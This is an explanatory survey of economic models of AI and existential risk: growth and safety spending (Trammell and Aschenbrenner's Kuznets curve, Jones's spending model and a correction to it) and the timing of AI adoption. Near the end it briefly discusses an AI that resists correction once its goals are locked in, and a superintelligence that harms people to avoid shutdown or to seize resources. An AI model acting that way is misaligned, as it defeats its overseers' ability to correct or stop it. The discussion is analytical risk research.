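Total utilitarianism treats the loss of future people as a loss of all their welfare. Average utilitarianism is concerned with how well off people are on average, so the end of humanity matters mainly because later generations would have been richer and raised the average. Méjean and colleagues put both views, and everything between them, into one formula:

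W = N^β × (average welfare above a threshold).

N is the number of people in the present and all future generations. The formula gives total utilitarianism when β = 1 and average utilitarianism when β = 0. The threshold is the level of consumption at which, for a total utilitarian, adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse.

They use this formula to rank three climate policies: carrying on as usual, limiting warming to 3°C and limiting it to 2°C. The yearly extinction risk starts at 0.1% and rises with every degree of warming above 1°C. They apply no pure time preference, so the calculation has to cover 10,000 years. A much shorter calculation could wrongly favour carrying on as usual, because it would leave out many of the people whom climate policy might save.

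With a curvature of 1.5, the total utilitarian prefers the 2°C limit to the 3°C limit even if each degree adds only 1 in 10 million to the yearly extinction risk. The average utilitarian prefers it only when each degree adds about 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 10,000 with a curvature of 2.5. Among the risks tested, the average utilitarian therefore needs 100 to 1,000 times more added risk to justify the stricter limit. Above those levels, both prefer the 2°C limit.

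Higher curvature doesn't always favour the same policy, because it has two effects and either can be larger. It reduces the welfare people lose by giving up some consumption, but it also reduces the amount by which rich future generations' welfare would exceed the threshold, and so the value of ensuring they exist.

The later paper *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) finds that people with very low and very high aversion to inequality should both want immediate climate action. A stronger preference for large populations favors lower emissions, but makes almost no difference at those extremes. This agreement may not carry over to AI, because limiting warming means giving up some consumption, while forgoing AI could also mean giving up decades of life for everyone now alive.

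## Does growth eventually make the world safer?

In Jones's model, AI is the only thing that can end humanity. The real world also has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses, so there is a risk even without further progress. Growth might lower that risk in the long run, because new technology includes new defences and richer people will pay more for safety. If so, even a planner who cares only about survival may want faster progress.

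### From Russian roulette to a Kuznets curve

Jones's "Life and Growth" (2016) treats invention as a game of Russian roulette. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe its simplest model, each new technology raises consumption but may kill everyone on arrival, and one that does no harm at first stays harmless. Let π be the risk per unit of proportional progress, so that with π = 0.1 an advance of 1% carries a 0.1% risk. The planner keeps inventing until

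v(c) = 1/π.

This is the stopping rule from Jones's AI model with 1/π in place of g/δ, so a π of 0.1 gives the same stopping points as 10% growth at a 1% hazard rate. With γ below 1, v(c) approaches 1/(1 − γ) as people get richer. If π is also small enough, the planner never stops, and one of the inventions is eventually fatal.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises a more detailed version of the model, in which inventors can also choose to work on safety, and society moves money and research towards safety as incomes rise.

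Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk in a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In his model, one sector makes consumption goods, C, and the other makes safety goods, H. The hazard rate is proportional to C^ε / H^β, so doubling the output of both sectors multiplies it by 2^(ε−β).

If β is larger than ε, growth makes the world safer even when the share spent on safety never changes. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version concentrates on cases where ε is larger than β. If ε is only a little larger, risk rises at first and then falls as society shifts workers and researchers into safety. If ε is much larger, no such shift is fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

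Aschenbrenner called the rise and fall of risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality also rises and then falls as countries develop. Nancy Stokey derived a similar curve for pollution in 1998. In her model, pollution grows with the economy while people are poor and falls sharply once they can afford to reduce it.

### Technology without a safety policy

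Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version of December 2024 starts with a simpler model, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Humanity's chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is e^(−X), where X, the cumulative risk, is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time. Adding up the same area by level of technology gives

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Moving through the same levels faster therefore lowers the total, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one.

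Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and falls by 2% a year as technology improves. Cumulative risk is then 0.001/0.02, or 0.05, and the chance of survival is 95%. If technology advances twice as fast through the same levels, cumulative risk halves and the chance of survival rises to 97.5%. If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, and humanity's chance of survival falls to 50% after about 690 years and continues falling toward zero.

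Reversing growth would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

This model does not show that the hazard rate will ever fall. Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which it will be either safe or gone. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that they have mostly asserted this, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree in their January 2025 slides that there has been surprisingly little defence of the view.

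The value of reducing risk this century depends heavily on whether the time of perils is real, meaning that risk is high now but will later fall. If the risk stayed at 20% a century forever, humanity would last four more centuries on average, and halving this century's risk would add only half a century. If all later centuries were safe, the same reduction would raise the chance of a very long future from 80% to 90%. *Summary: High risk, low reward* (Harris, 2023) introduces Thorstad's wider challenge to the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, and that challenge depends on this difference.

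Thorstad cited Aschenbrenner's earlier model as an example of an argument for the time of perils and criticised it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives his criticism.

### A planner who can buy safety

The newer model adds a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a share x of it, so C = Ax. The rest pays for safety, or is lost because the planner bans dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

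δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1,

where δ̄ is a constant. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and the planner does nothing, the hazard rate doubles. If the planner also halves x, so that consumption stays where it was, the hazard rate ends up at half its original level. Growth thus makes the world more dangerous by default but also provides more than enough resources to make it safer.

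To decide how much safety to buy, the planner compares the last unit of consumption with the last unit of safety. Raising consumption by 1% adds utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard rate by β%, which costs βδW, where W is the value of humanity's future. Once the planner has begun to buy safety, the two are equal, so

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βW).

At first people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, and the hazard rate is low. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are richer and the hazard rate is higher, the planner starts spending on safety. If γ is 1.5, W approaches an upper limit because utility does, while C^(−0.5) halves every time consumption quadruples. The hazard rate then falls towards zero, fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite.

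Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. With γ = 1, the value of the future grows in proportion to time, so the hazard rate falls like 1/t. That is too slow, because the cumulative hazard, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., still grows without limit. With γ below 1, the utility from extra consumption grows as fast as the value of the future, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level.

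This condition is a serious weakness, because the evidence from work and safety prices is compatible with a γ slightly below 1. If γ were 0.8, with α and β as above and both growth and the discount rate at 2%, the hazard rate would settle at 0.2% a year, and humanity would then last another 500 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy in such cases, because it brings that permanent hazard sooner.

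The optimistic result also requires β to be larger than α. If they are equal, the planner can hold the hazard rate steady by freezing consumption but can lower it only by cutting consumption, and the chance of survival is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption by pointing out that if it is false, catastrophe is unavoidable at any speed unless consumption falls to zero. This is a good reply if all that matters is whether humanity survives forever, but anyone who would value an extra 10,000 years still has a reason to care about speed.

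Technology can keep improving without end and still improve too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, for example, technology that grows as a power of time must grow faster than t⁵. Steady exponential growth meets this condition, while linear growth is too slow.

In 1995, Baranzini and Bourguignon looked for conditions under which the growth path with the highest discounted welfare would also have the lowest chance of extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the two paths never fully coincide, because a planner who cared only about survival would spend more on safety than one who maximized discounted welfare.

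### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran this model with the same α and β, but set γ to 1.5 and both the growth rate and the discount rate to 2%. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. At present, a year of life is worth about four years of consumption, and the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year. The hazard rate peaks at a little under 0.2% around year 100 and then declines. Humanity's chance of survival from the present onwards is about 65%.

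Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and δ̄ to match today's assumed hazard rate and to make the curve easy to see, with a peak about 25 years from now, so the 65% is not a forecast. The absence of safety spending before the peak is also an artefact of the model's assumptions. In a variant where the first safety measures are extremely effective, spending starts early and rises gradually while the hazard rate is still climbing.

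The danger lasts a very long time in the simulation. The hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, and roughly two-thirds of the remaining cumulative risk lies more than a century away. By year 400 the planner gives up more than 97% of potential consumption for safety. Even so, people are about ten times as rich as in year 100, because technology has advanced 400-fold.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that all technology jumps ten years ahead overnight and grows normally from there. Skipping those ten years removes their hazard, which lowers cumulative risk by 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011. This multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it from 65% to 65.7%.

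That is a small gain for ten years of progress. By comparison, cutting the hazard rate by a tenth at every date would raise the chance of survival to about 68%. If the ten-year leap carried a one-time risk above 1.1%, humanity would be safer without it. A leap of a hundred years would be worth a one-time risk of up to about 13%, and one that ended all later danger would be worth a risk of up to 35%. At the 5% to 10% that AI researchers gave as their median estimates of existential risk, the ten-year leap would not be worth taking but the longer ones would be, provided that AI advanced everything else as well.

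Acceleration also brings danger closer to people alive now. In the simulation, the ten-year leap raises the chance of a catastrophe within the next 25 years from 3.4% to about 4%, because the most dangerous years come sooner. A planner with a person-affecting view might reject the leap for that reason, unless extra consumption or longer lives made up for the added risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that growth can have a similar effect to moral concern for the future, since a planner chooses more safety when it is richer or more patient. With the simulation's parameter values, patience has the larger effect. In the long run, a permanent 1% improvement in technology lowers the hazard rate at each date by about 0.2%, while cutting the discount rate by 1%, from 2% to 1.98%, lowers it by about 0.8%. Growth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

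### When progress itself is the danger

The danger discussed so far has all been state risk. Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts made some of the sharpest criticisms of Aschenbrenner's first model. Their *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* dismisses some common objections as weak but finds others strong enough that Aschenbrenner's paper should not greatly change people's views. One extension in their *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* adds a technology that can cause catastrophe as soon as someone discovers it, before anyone uses it. The later versions of Aschenbrenner's model include this kind of risk, called transition risk.

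Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. Suppose progress doubles in speed and safety policy stays the same. With ζ = 1, each year is twice as dangerous, but reaching a given level of technology takes half as many years, so the total risk does not change. This is the case in Jones's models, where risk depends on how far technology advances, not how fast. With ζ = 2, each year is four times as dangerous and the total risk doubles. With ζ below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

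A planner who is already spending on safety tolerates faster growth. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 5. This surprisingly high limit depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases does this because it can catch an outbreak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model is not a thorough study of transition risk and that its effects remain ambiguous.

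If all risk were transition risk, stopping progress would be safest. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to earlier work that treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress improves both consumption and the chance of survival, so there is no tradeoff between them. Growth can be too fast if risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, according to a passage from the paper that the business blog 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026). But if there is any state risk at all, the safest rate is still above zero.

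The safest growth rate could be positive but still very low. Suppose that state risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate. Growth is then safest at the rate where the two risks are equal. If growth of 2% a year brings a transition risk of 0.01%, the safest rate is about 6%. If it brings a transition risk of 1%, the safest rate is about 0.6%, well below the present one. The dispute therefore depends on how much of today's danger comes from existing things, such as nuclear stockpiles, and how much comes from making new ones. No one has measured that split, and it could be very different for advanced AI than it was in the past.

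### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results apply when all technology accelerates together, so that vaccines arrive sooner along with the ability to engineer viruses. They write that bringing risky inventions forward without the matching safeguards does not necessarily lower risk. Some readers have nonetheless taken these results as a case against slowing AI. *AI acceleration*, a commentary on the December 2024 paper in Faster, please!, ends by telling policymakers that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all."

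They give an example in which safety improves as time passes, however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology without also speeding up safety can then make the cumulative risk infinite instead of finite, which reduces the chance of survival to zero. Bostrom's timing model includes a similar assumption, that researchers make the system safer while its launch is delayed. Whether delay helps depends on how much of the progress in safety comes with time rather than with technology. Faster computers may not shorten the time needed for treaties and public understanding, but AI could speed up some technical safety research as much as it speeds up everything else.

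In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh separates dangerous capability from defences, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine in A. He treats each as a stock, and the risk of extinction depends on the balance between them. On this view, faster economic growth could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on which stock grows faster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argues that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even several years of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones might be very valuable.

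Another objection in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* is that the case for speed may fail if the peak of risk ahead is very high, as it might be with AI. In the model, a higher peak doesn't weaken the case for speed, because getting past it faster removes more risk. The objection is stronger as a claim that speed may be less valuable than the alternatives. If society can spend more on safety without slowing growth, it can lower the peak before reaching it, which may do far more good than reaching it sooner.

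In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth lowers risk partly because it brings severe regulation sooner. They do not oppose regulation, and they note that nothing in their paper supports the view that society should never give up much consumption for safety, which is how a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen might be read.

### Will richer societies actually buy the safety?

The model assumes that policy is optimal from the start, but governments seem not to fund even cheap safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over a decade could cut existential risk in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. About 0.06% of the world's consumption could therefore reduce the risk by at least 5%. The estimate rests on educated guesses about the size of the risk, but it would have to be wrong by a very large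 factor to make present policy look optimal.

Wealth may also fail to help when rivalry causes the danger. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft argued that states take risks because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. Richer rivals can afford more safety but also more weapons, and neither wants to fall behind. Wealth is more likely to help with pollution, because a city that cleans its own air gets much of the benefit whatever other cities do. Snodin and Holness-Tofts also wanted the model to include people who cause catastrophes on purpose, since they would not become more careful as incomes rose.

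Growiec and Prettner see two ways the Kuznets curve could fail for AI. Countries and companies might not coordinate, or people might lock in an AI's goals before they recognise the danger. In the second case, becoming richer afterwards would not help, because the AI would no longer accept correction.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but they argue that policy need not be perfect. If governments will eventually weigh safety against consumption reasonably, growth brings that time closer. Slowing growth then lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh this benefit. This argument is more convincing for dangers that build up over decades, because the planner in their model adjusts safety spending the moment technology changes, while governments can take years to agree on a law. If AI compressed decades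 of progress into a few years, the world would face new dangers under outdated rules.

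## How much should be spent on making AI safer?

Besides deciding whether and when to build powerful AI, a society can pay to make it less dangerous. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to reduce the risk.

His short argument uses the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so each person should be willing to give up more than a year's output. If the danger comes at some point in the next twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. This figure doesn't include any benefit to future generations. It is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and it doesn't show that money can remove it.

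Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans cut back economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high as the risk from Covid-19 was, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He admits that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that society would give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%.

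The Covid loss was also mostly a one-time cost. Scaled up to a 1% risk, it comes to about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year if spread over a decade. If it averted a 0.3% risk of death, Americans paid only around $1 million for each life saved, a tenth of the official value of a life. The Covid comparison therefore supports large spending on AI safety, but much less than the short argument does.

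### Jones's model

The short argument leaves out how well the money works. In the model, a one-time risk of extinction arrives after T years. Until then people spend a share s of GDP on safety each year, and the remaining risk is

p = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here p₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and sT is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP. In Jones's baseline, p₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%.

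The best level of spending, x, satisfies

u′(c) = −p′(x) × βV,

where V is the value of life after the danger has passed and β discounts it by 1% a year. The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by what survival is worth. Jones sets γ at 2 and starts from a value of life of 180 years' consumption. After he allows for people being ten years older when the danger arrives, and for discounting, about 120 years' worth remain.

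The baseline counts only people alive today. To include later generations, Jones adds their welfare to V. His one example counts a future population as large as the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. These are his results:

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP each year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
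| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
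| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Spending is highest when safety work is moderately effective. If the work achieves little, people would rather keep their money, and if it is very effective, they don't need to buy as much.

Since nobody knows these parameters, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and cut the share of runs with zero spending to 15.0%. When the initial risk was instead allowed to range up to 10%, optimal spending averaged 20.7% and was zero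 in 12.8% of runs.

### When the best amount is zero

Some spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. Let w be what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline, w is half of 1% of 120, or 0.6. Jones's approximate rule is that the best spending is zero when

ξ × T × w < 1.

His baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worth it. It would not be worth it if ξ or φ were five times smaller, or if the initial risk were 0.1%.

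But the rule seems to contain a mistake in its units. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Removing all of it is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so removing half is worth 0.3, and people would be paying a full year of GDP for a benefit worth 0.3 years. The factor T makes this hard to see, because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the reduction in risk but only one year when it calculates the cost.

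The baseline result has the same problem. Annual consumption is about $56,000 per person, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the remaining life of a typical American ten years from now at $7.5 million, so this reduction is worth about $25,000. The planner therefore spends more than three times what the reduction is worth by Jones's own value of life. The short argument doesn't have this problem because it spreads the $100,000 over the years.

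If the cost is counted in every year and Jones's other assumptions are unchanged, the best spending becomes zero in every row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%. By a rough calculation, more than four-fifths of the runs in his main simulation would also give zero. Jones repeated the original figures in slides from August 2025, and they also appear in Gilson's (2026) interview with him for Stanford's business school.

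Large spending can still be reasonable after the correction. With ten years to prepare, the correction has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller, so optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Those risks are the median estimates from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. At the baseline effectiveness, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%, so the model no longer supports Jones's claim that a 1% risk is enough.

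### Paying for a list of projects

Jones's model also assumes that the first billion dollars spent on safety achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion. In practice, a government would start with the most promising projects. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley begin with a list of such projects and ask whether it passes the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use.

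Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's estimate that spending less than $400 billion would lower a ten-year risk of 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points. That risk covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, the reduction would save more than 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays at once and the benefit arrives ten years later, so discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

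These assumptions are deliberately unfavourable. The paper's best estimate is that the list would cut the risk by 0.5 points. With that figure, a value of life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. If each year of healthy life is instead valued at $100,000, which is closer to the values used in medicine, the benefit of the 0.1-point reduction is $412 billion, barely above the cost.

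The weak step is the estimate that the projects would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours, and claim that the projects would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a judgement, but it is easier to assess than a guess about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve.

Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year. Under the paper's cautious assumptions, that sum would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. Both papers conclude that governments spend too little, but their annual budgets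 for AI differ by a factor of 300.

Shulman and Thornley expect the returns to fall steeply as spending grows, partly because each safeguard leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either one alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25. The same should hold for AI if, say, better training makes dangerous behaviour rarer and better monitoring catches what remains. But safeguards can also make each other more effective. A test that detects deception is more useful if researchers know how to correct a system that fails it.

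### What the world spends now

Shulman and Thornley estimated that, at the time they wrote, less than $100 million a year was spent on catastrophic risks from AI. Spending has since grown quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists grants from the main philanthropic funders that add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

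The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research backed by public bodies in several countries and by companies and charities. UK AISI announced total support of £27 million for the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million contribution to it.

These figures leave out AI companies' internal spending on safety. Even if that were five times the philanthropic total for 2026, all safety spending together would be about $11 billion, or 0.035% of American GDP. Jones's 1% is nearly 30 times as much.

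It is much easier to tell whether present spending is too low than whether the right figure is 1% or 8% of GDP. There are about 340 million Americans, so at $10 million a life, an extra $1 billion pays for itself if it saves 100 of them on average. To do that, it has to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million, which is one part in 34,000 of a 1% risk. Jones's baseline assumes that $1 billion would achieve less than half of that reduction, but he set that figure by guessing what tens of trillions of dollars would do. His assumption seems too pessimistic for the next few billion dollars, unless safety work is useless or harmful.

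Justifying much larger budgets requires stronger evidence. To be worthwhile, spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would have to remove about 9% of a 1% risk, but Jones's baseline formula implies it would remove only about 3%.

### Can money buy safety?

Jones's simulations cover a wide range of effectiveness for safety spending, but they never let spending increase the danger. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, doubted that such spending reduces risk at all, and many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its average effect is a fifth of what its supporters hope for, so it needs to be five times as powerful to justify the same cost.

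This could happen, for example, if safety research makes AI more capable. A method that gets a system to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, so companies may deploy it sooner and more widely. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so the two kinds of spending are hard to separate. He put all AI investment in the United States at about 1% of GDP, the same as Jones's minimum for safety alone. Funders can partly avoid the problem by choosing work with little commercial use, such as testing for dangerous behaviour or securing systems against theft, but this leaves fewer projects to fund and makes a budget of hundreds of billions harder to use well.

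The field is also short of people. If a researcher with enough computing power cost $1 million a year, $310 billion would employ 310,000 of them for a year. A sudden increase in spending would mostly raise the pay of those who already know the subject. People who can choose which projects to fund are scarce as well. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, expects to give $250 million in 2026 with a staff of two for this work. Training more researchers takes years, which is a reason to increase spending early and steadily if the danger is a decade away, but extra money can do much less if the danger is two years away.

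Spending on safety can also take forms other than research. In the Covid comparison, "spending" meant economic activity that people gave up. A country could make the same kind of sacrifice by slowing its use of AI or restricting it to narrow tasks, both of which Jones lists as possible strategies. These need fewer scientists, but they give up some of the benefit of AI. Jones's model leaves out that loss because it takes future income as given.

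### What people pay to avoid extinction

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, compares the value he places on a life with what the United States has spent on protection from asteroids. Chevalier estimates that the country spent at most $3 billion on a programme that halved the danger. Over ten years, this lowered each American's risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000, equivalent to saving roughly 4,000 lives. The country therefore paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

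The halving is Chevalier's own guess, and the cost of the next life saved could be much higher than the average. But the low figure doesn't seem to reflect public opposition, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or may truly consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. If the first explanation is right, the asteroid budget is a mistake that governments should correct, and it would be odd to use it as a guide to the right budget for AI.

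Even her figure of $0.75 million a life would justify spending far more than the world does now. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $7,500 per American, or about 0.4% of GDP a year for twenty years. This would justify spending over $100 billion a year, but only if the money removed the whole risk.

Her other objection is that safety spending protects people who don't pay for it. Someone who stays at home during a pandemic gets much of the benefit, but a country that prevents an AI catastrophe also protects every other country. Other countries may therefore leave the spending to whoever pays first, or take more risks themselves. This makes the spending harder to arrange but no less worthwhile for the country that pays, since the main calculations in Jones and in Shulman and Thornley count only American lives.

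The economist Joshua Gans objects that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that nobody will do this because AI is too valuable. He finds this value reassuring because, in the story he criticises, a superintelligence kills people to stop them from shutting it down. If people depended on it for their prosperity, they would not want to shut it down, so it would have no reason to attack.

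This argument addresses only the danger that an AI would harm people because it felt threatened by them. An AI that wanted the world's resources for its own purposes could harm people even if they posed no threat. And an AI that most people value could still be threatened by a government or a small group that wants to turn it off. Gans also thinks that malicious people could use AI to cause great harm well before any superintelligence arrives, and he wants more attention to that risk. His argument gives no reason to cut spending on defences against it.

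## When is it best to slow down or pause?

A society can also reduce risk by developing or adopting AI more slowly. Delay gives people time to learn how dangerous the technology is and gives researchers time to make it safer, which is the progress that k measures in Bostrom's model. It also preserves the option of stopping, since people can abandon a technology more easily before they come to depend on it. That option is useful only if people keep learning about the danger, because without bad news they would have no reason to stop.

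### Waiting for bad news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster, but with probability μ it will turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If a disaster is coming, it has a chance λ of arriving each year. Every sector then using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. With probability η, a sector can't switch back to the old technology.

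Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so μ falls over time. The planner switches a sector to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, ρ is the discount rate, and D is the damage as a multiple of the new output. The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector, which is the old output it could have returned to plus the damage in excess of the new output.

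In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using AI can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula then gives these shares of the economy that should be using the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
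|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so when μ falls from 4% to 2%, the planner can accept about twice as much damage in the next sector to adopt AI.

Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, taking almost 60 years to reach every sector instead of about 40, because its damage grows along with its abilities. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of a loss that grows by 2.6% a year is 71 times its first-year value, compared with 500 times for a loss that grows by 3.8%. Delay sacrifices relatively little, because most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future.

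This result depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 6%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 31 years for the slower technology and 24 for the faster one, so the paradox disappears from the example. It also disappears if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman must assume that growth stays below the discount rate, because their planner is risk-neutral and would otherwise place an infinite value on the future. Their model therefore doesn't apply to the 10% growth in Jones's examples at ordinary discount rates.

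### Learning by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner can learn about a technology's harms without adopting it. They justify this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes the opposite, that people discover harms by using AI in the real world.

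Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's model make different assumptions about how people learn of AI's dangers. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, news about the danger arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses AI or none does. In Gans's, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so people learn nothing if nobody adopts it. Gans calls the first process "lab learning" and the second learning by doing.

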